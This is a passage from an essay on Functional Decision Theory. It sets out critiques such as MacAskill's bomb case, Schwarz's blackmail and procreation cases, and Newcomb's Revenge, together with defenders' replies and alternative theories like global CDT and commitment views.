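Taking the left box is the better policy unless *L* is more than 10²⁶ dollars. If *L* is $1,000,000, Arbital's figure for the value of a life, that policy loses 10⁻¹⁸ dollars on average. At that value of *L*, it would still be the better policy as long as the Predictor was wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

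FDT therefore recommends the left box, even to an agent who is looking at the bomb. This verdict depends on averaging over situations she knows she is not in. Out of 10²⁴ agents with this policy, one on average finds a bomb and dies, while the rest find an empty box and save $100 each. An agent who sees a bomb knows she is not among the rest, so she knows that the left box will cost her *L* dollars and the right box $100.

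MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her, she should choose the act that brings her the most. CDT and EDT both satisfy the principle, since they recommend taking the right box. He finds FDT's recommendation less plausible than even the strangest recommendations of CDT or EDT. One objection is that nobody should be completely certain of what she sees. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

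Guaranteed Payoffs rules out much more than taking the bomb. Under this principle, an agent who sees two full boxes should take both, and Parfit's motorist should keep his money once he is in town. But the principle doesn't apply to the ordinary Newcomb's Problem, where the agent cannot see whether the opaque box is full.

### What the simulated agent saw

MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw. One commenter on his post pointed out that the best policy depends on this. An agent's choice if she sees a bomb can differ from her choice if she sees an empty left box, so she has four possible policies. The table gives their expected losses when *L* is $1,000,000.

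| If she sees a bomb | If the left box is empty | Loss if the simulation saw a bomb | Loss if the simulation saw an empty left box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $10⁻¹⁸ | $10⁻¹⁸ |
| Right | Left | Just under $100 | $10⁻²² |
| Left | Right | Just over $100 | Almost $1,000,000 |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |

If the Predictor's simulation saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take the right box when there is a bomb in the left. An agent who follows this policy and sees a bomb can conclude that the Predictor made a mistake, and FDT recommends that she pay the $100 for the right box. The case therefore counts against FDT only if the Predictor simulated how the agent would respond to a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) rewrites the case to make this explicit.

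A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) identified another problem with the note. Some agents might always do the opposite of what a note predicts. If the Predictor left every agent a note truthfully stating her prediction, she would be wrong about all of these agents, so she could not be nearly infallible about everyone. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) suggests a repair in which the Predictor works out what the agent would do after reading the note, and leaves both the note and the bomb only if the agent would then take the right box. The case is then consistent, and FDT does recommend the left box.

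### Defenses of taking the left box

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, compares the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favor, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational. Given the odds stated in the problem, an agent who takes the left box does best.

This is a good answer to anyone who calls the policy bad. It is weaker as advice to someone standing in front of the bomb, who, unlike the gambler, has not yet lost. A closer comparison would be a casino that lets gamblers withdraw their stakes after seeing the dice, but offers good odds only to people it expects not to withdraw. The two sides disagree about whether a gambler who sees a losing throw should withdraw.

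MacAskill doubts that we should judge choices by the agent's earlier probabilities. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, he says, avocado is the better choice, yet she should obviously eat hummus. Demski replies that the policy with the highest value by her earlier probabilities is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer. That answers the example, since what she would eat doesn't affect what she likes. The bomb case is different because what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects whether there is one.

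*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that an agent who takes the left box knows she will burn. As in the simulation reply to counterfactual mugging, she may be the simulated agent, whose choice of the left box leads the Predictor to leave it empty. Counting cases gives this some support. If 10²⁴ agents would all take the left box, then 10²⁴ simulated agents see a bomb, but on average only one real agent does. An agent who sees a bomb and is sure she will take the left box should therefore be almost sure she is simulated.

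An agent who cares only about herself can still take the right box. One commenter on MacAskill's post reasons that the simulation ends as soon as the simulated agent chooses, so the choice makes no difference to that agent, while the real agent burns if she takes the left box. The commenter adds that updateless decision theory (UDT) cannot accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". A defender can reply that, before looking, even this agent would have bound herself to take the left box.

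The simulation defense also fails if the Predictor does not create a conscious being who sees a bomb. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) stipulates that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent knows that she is real. FDT still recommends the left box.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the bomb to ransomware. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. The attack costs him money if the company refuses to pay, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. He will almost never attack a company that always refuses, but once in a trillion trillion times he will wrongly expect such a company to pay, and it will lose its data. On this account, the loss is part of following a good policy, and games often require a player to accept a loss in one outcome to gain in others.

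The comparison makes the bomb case less bizarre, but game theory gives no single answer. Demski notes that taking the left box is the best strategy for the game as a whole, while taking the right box follows if each move must also be best at the point where the player makes it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the word "rational" does not settle which standard to use.

It also objects to cases in which one payoff dwarfs the other, because fear may distort our judgment. If we replace the bomb with a $200 fine, an agent who sees the fine would lose only $100 more by taking the left box. That loss is easier to accept, but taking the left box still violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

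### Blackmail for a dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone with a secret that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. He threatens only people he expects to pay, and he predicts this extremely well, though not infallibly. The victim is certain she will never be in a similar situation again.

Suppose ruin costs $100,000 and the blackmailer is wrong about one in a million of the people who would pay and one in a million of those who would refuse. People who would refuse lose 10 cents on average, and people who would pay lose almost $1, so refusing is the better policy. If he were wrong about one person in a thousand, refusing would cost about $100 on average and FDT would recommend paying. The policies are equally good when he is wrong about one person in 100,001.

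A reader complained in 2022 that Schwarz had overlooked that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that his objection needs only one possible blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and the figures above describe one.

The victim can see that she has received a threat. She can pay $1 or lose $100,000, and Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse to pay.

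According to *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, it doesn't matter that payers do better once they face a threat, because followers of FDT never face one. This is a strong answer if the blackmailer is infallible, since he would never threaten someone who will refuse, and the case contradicts itself. But Schwarz's blackmailer occasionally makes such a threat. Because this is rare, a policy of refusing has a small expected loss, but that doesn't give someone who has been threatened a reason to accept ruin.

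Defenders also warn that an agent who abandons the best policy when she sees the loss will face that loss more often. With the same blackmailer, people who would pay receive a threat 999,999 times in a million, while people who would refuse are threatened once in a million. This is a decisive objection to anyone who hopes to be known for refusing but would make an exception for a real threat, because her policy is to pay and the blackmailer will predict that. It does not refute a causal theorist, who already accepts that it is better to be someone who refuses but denies that this is a reason to refuse once the threat has arrived.

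Another defender argues that if the victim refuses, she is very probably only a hypothetical person the blackmailer considered and decided not to threaten. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

If a blackmailer is committed to threatening everyone, his threat does not depend on how the victim would respond, so FDT recommends paying the dollar, as CDT does. But if he made this commitment because he expected people like her to give in, the commitment depends on her policy, and FDT can again recommend refusing. Even a few blackmailers who threaten everyone regardless of how they would respond can make paying the best policy. If one in a thousand does so, refusing costs at least $100 on average, while paying costs at most $1.

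### A father who reasoned the same way

In Schwarz's other case, a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, but she also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, she might not exist, and she would rather exist miserably than not exist.

Suppose she values not existing at 0, a miserable life at 80 and a happy, childless life at 100. Let *q* be the probability that she would not exist if FDT recommended remaining childless. She then compares:

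- FDT recommends having a child: 80
- FDT recommends remaining childless: 100(1 − *q*)

Having a child is the better policy whenever *q* is above 0.2. But she can see that she exists, and remaining childless will not change that. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

Someone designing an agent might make her refuse to pay blackmailers, because her disposition would influence who threatens her. That defense is unavailable in the daughter's case, because her disposition did not influence her father. Schwarz points out that under FDT she considers what would follow if FDT in general gave different advice, not only what follows from her own character.

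*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* replies that Schwarz compares people who face different problems. A CDT follower whose father followed FDT can remain childless without supposing that her father would have done the same. In a revised version called Procreation\*, each woman's father followed the same theory as she does. FDT followers then have children and live miserably, while CDT followers never exist because their fathers had no children. FDT does better if we compare families.

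This corrects the comparison but does not help the daughter decide. A critic says in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that the miserable women could do better by following CDT. The defender answers that they can choose only whether to have a child, not which theory to follow. A causal theorist can then restate the objection without mentioning theories, since a woman who already exists will be happier if she has no children.

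A commenter on Schwarz's post offers a better reply. If the father faced exactly the same choice, his existence depended on his father's reasoning, and so on back through the generations. Some ancestor must have had a parent who did not follow FDT. If that ancestor knew this, FDT would have recommended remaining childless, and the later generations would not exist. Schwarz says only that the daughter has reason to believe her father faced the same choice, so the story is possible, but someone in the family must have been mistaken or faced a different choice.

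### Losses that are not rare

In a case from the blog Bentham's Bulldog, a predictor puts everyone in the world to sleep and wakes only those who, he predicts, will painfully cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, so someone who would do it has a 99.9% chance of waking, and someone who would not has a 0.1% chance. If waking is worth much more than a leg, the best policy is to cut off the leg. But thirty years later, the agent can see that she will stay awake whatever she does, and the blog concludes that cutting off the leg would be crazy.

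Of every 1,000 people with this policy, 999 will face the loss, so defenders cannot answer that it is rare. They answer that nearly all of these people would still be asleep if they had not been willing to lose a leg. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $100. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay *because* his willingness to pay saved him needs to explain why the same reasoning does not justify losing a leg. It might matter that the driver receives the money while nobody gains from the leg, but under FDT this is relevant only if the agent cares about it.

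*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (Schwarz 2022) challenges the assumption that one-boxing is the best policy. In its "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box if and only if she finds that the agent would take *both* boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's Problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge game, but agents who do so leave with $1,000 if they are one-boxers in the ordinary problem and $1,001,000 if they are two-boxers. With perfect predictors, being a one-boxer pays better on average only if more than about 50.03% of the games an agent meets are ordinary ones.

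One reader replied that people often trust others because of their character, as in Newcomb's Problem, while vengeful demons are rare. This empirical claim is reasonable, though Schwarz doubts that people in such cases want only money. The Revenge game shows that a policy's average payoff depends on which situations we include. It does not refute the advice to choose the best policy, since an agent who expected mostly vengeful demons could choose to be a two-boxer.

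Defenders say that intuitions about a single act are what is in dispute, so a strong feeling that one should not take the bomb cannot settle the matter. Bentham's Bulldog answers that decision theory concerns which decisions are wise when we make them, not which dispositions are good to have. One reader of the post objected that this wins the argument by definition. The same complaint applies to a defender who defines success as the average payoff of a policy. A comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* cites Caspar Oesterheld's view that there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, and that choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory.

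Defenders also rely on intuitions about single acts when those intuitions support their view. They criticize EDT for recommending that people avoid gum that protects them, and they favor FDT for recommending paying the driver. They can still reject the intuition about the bomb, but they need a reason beyond its being an intuition.

### Taking one box but leaving the bomb

An agent can consistently take one box in Newcomb's Problem and refuse the bomb. The table compares CDT and FDT with several ways of doing both. It assumes that the Predictor simulated the agent's response to the bomb, and that the blackmailer is reliable enough for refusal to be the best policy.

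| View | Newcomb's Problem | Parfit's driver, once in town | Bomb | $1 blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Refuse | Right | Pay |
| EDT | One box | Refuse | Right | Pay |
| FDT with updating | One box | Refuse | Right | Pay |
| Gauthier's 1994 test | One box | Pay | Right | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Pay | Left | Refuse |

Followers of EDT take one box because that choice is good news about contents they cannot see. Once they see a bomb, their choice can no longer give them such news. They also make the mistakes of refusing the protective gum and paying the man who writes about termites. FDT with updating avoids both mistakes because the agent considers different outputs of her computation but holds fixed whatever she has observed.

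Both views imply that an agent may want to avoid information. Suppose she could face the bomb case blindfolded and without the note, and that the Predictor would then simulate a blindfolded agent. She would take the left box and almost certainly lose nothing. Without the blindfold, she would almost certainly see a bomb and pay $100. She should therefore pay nearly $100 not to find out whether the box she is about to take contains a bomb. Both views also imply that a driver who can predict what the motorist will do leaves him in the desert.

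Under Gauthier's 1994 test, an agent drops a plan once she would have been better off never adopting it. The motorist therefore still pays the driver, but the agent who sees the bomb gives up her plan to take the left box and pays $100 instead. These verdicts probably match many people's judgments more closely than those of either CDT or FDT.

As with the woman and the coconut, the test lets anyone who can predict her exploit her. She pays $100 in almost every game with the Predictor instead of losing next to nothing. She also pays in almost every encounter with the blackmailer, who has no reason to stop at $1. If ruin would cost her $100,000, he can demand $99,000 and expect to get it. The test also violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the motorist's case, so it does not satisfy MacAskill either.

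MacAskill prefers *global CDT*, which applies CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we evaluate. On this view, it can be right to become someone who cooperates and also right to defect. He does not call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition is rational and the act is not. Global CDT therefore endorses being a one-boxer but not the act of taking one box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects that it also fails in counterfactual mugging if the agent did not anticipate the offer. Once she knows that the coin landed tails, even a disposition to pay can only lose her money.

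Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent might need the ability to bind her future self. If she had bound herself before the prediction, she would take one box automatically, without deciding to. Schwarz can therefore grant that this behavior is profitable without calling it a rational choice. But this gives an agent who has not bound herself, and is still free to decide, no reason to take one box.

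*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps FDT's recommendations but gives up the claim that they are rational choices. It proposes one general commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. An agent who has committed this way takes the box with the bomb out of loyalty to her past self, while admitting that the right-hand box would be better for her now. The essay compares this to getting up early because one decided to the night before. Its author thinks FDT's defenders are closer to the truth, but offers the commitment view to people who find their claims absurd.

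A causal theorist can accept nearly all of this, since committing early causes later Predictors to expect her to keep the commitment. If she cannot break it when she sees the bomb, she has no choice left to assess. But if she can, she can still ask why she should keep it. Keeping it would be reasonable only if she valued loyalty to her past self more than her life, and most people do not.
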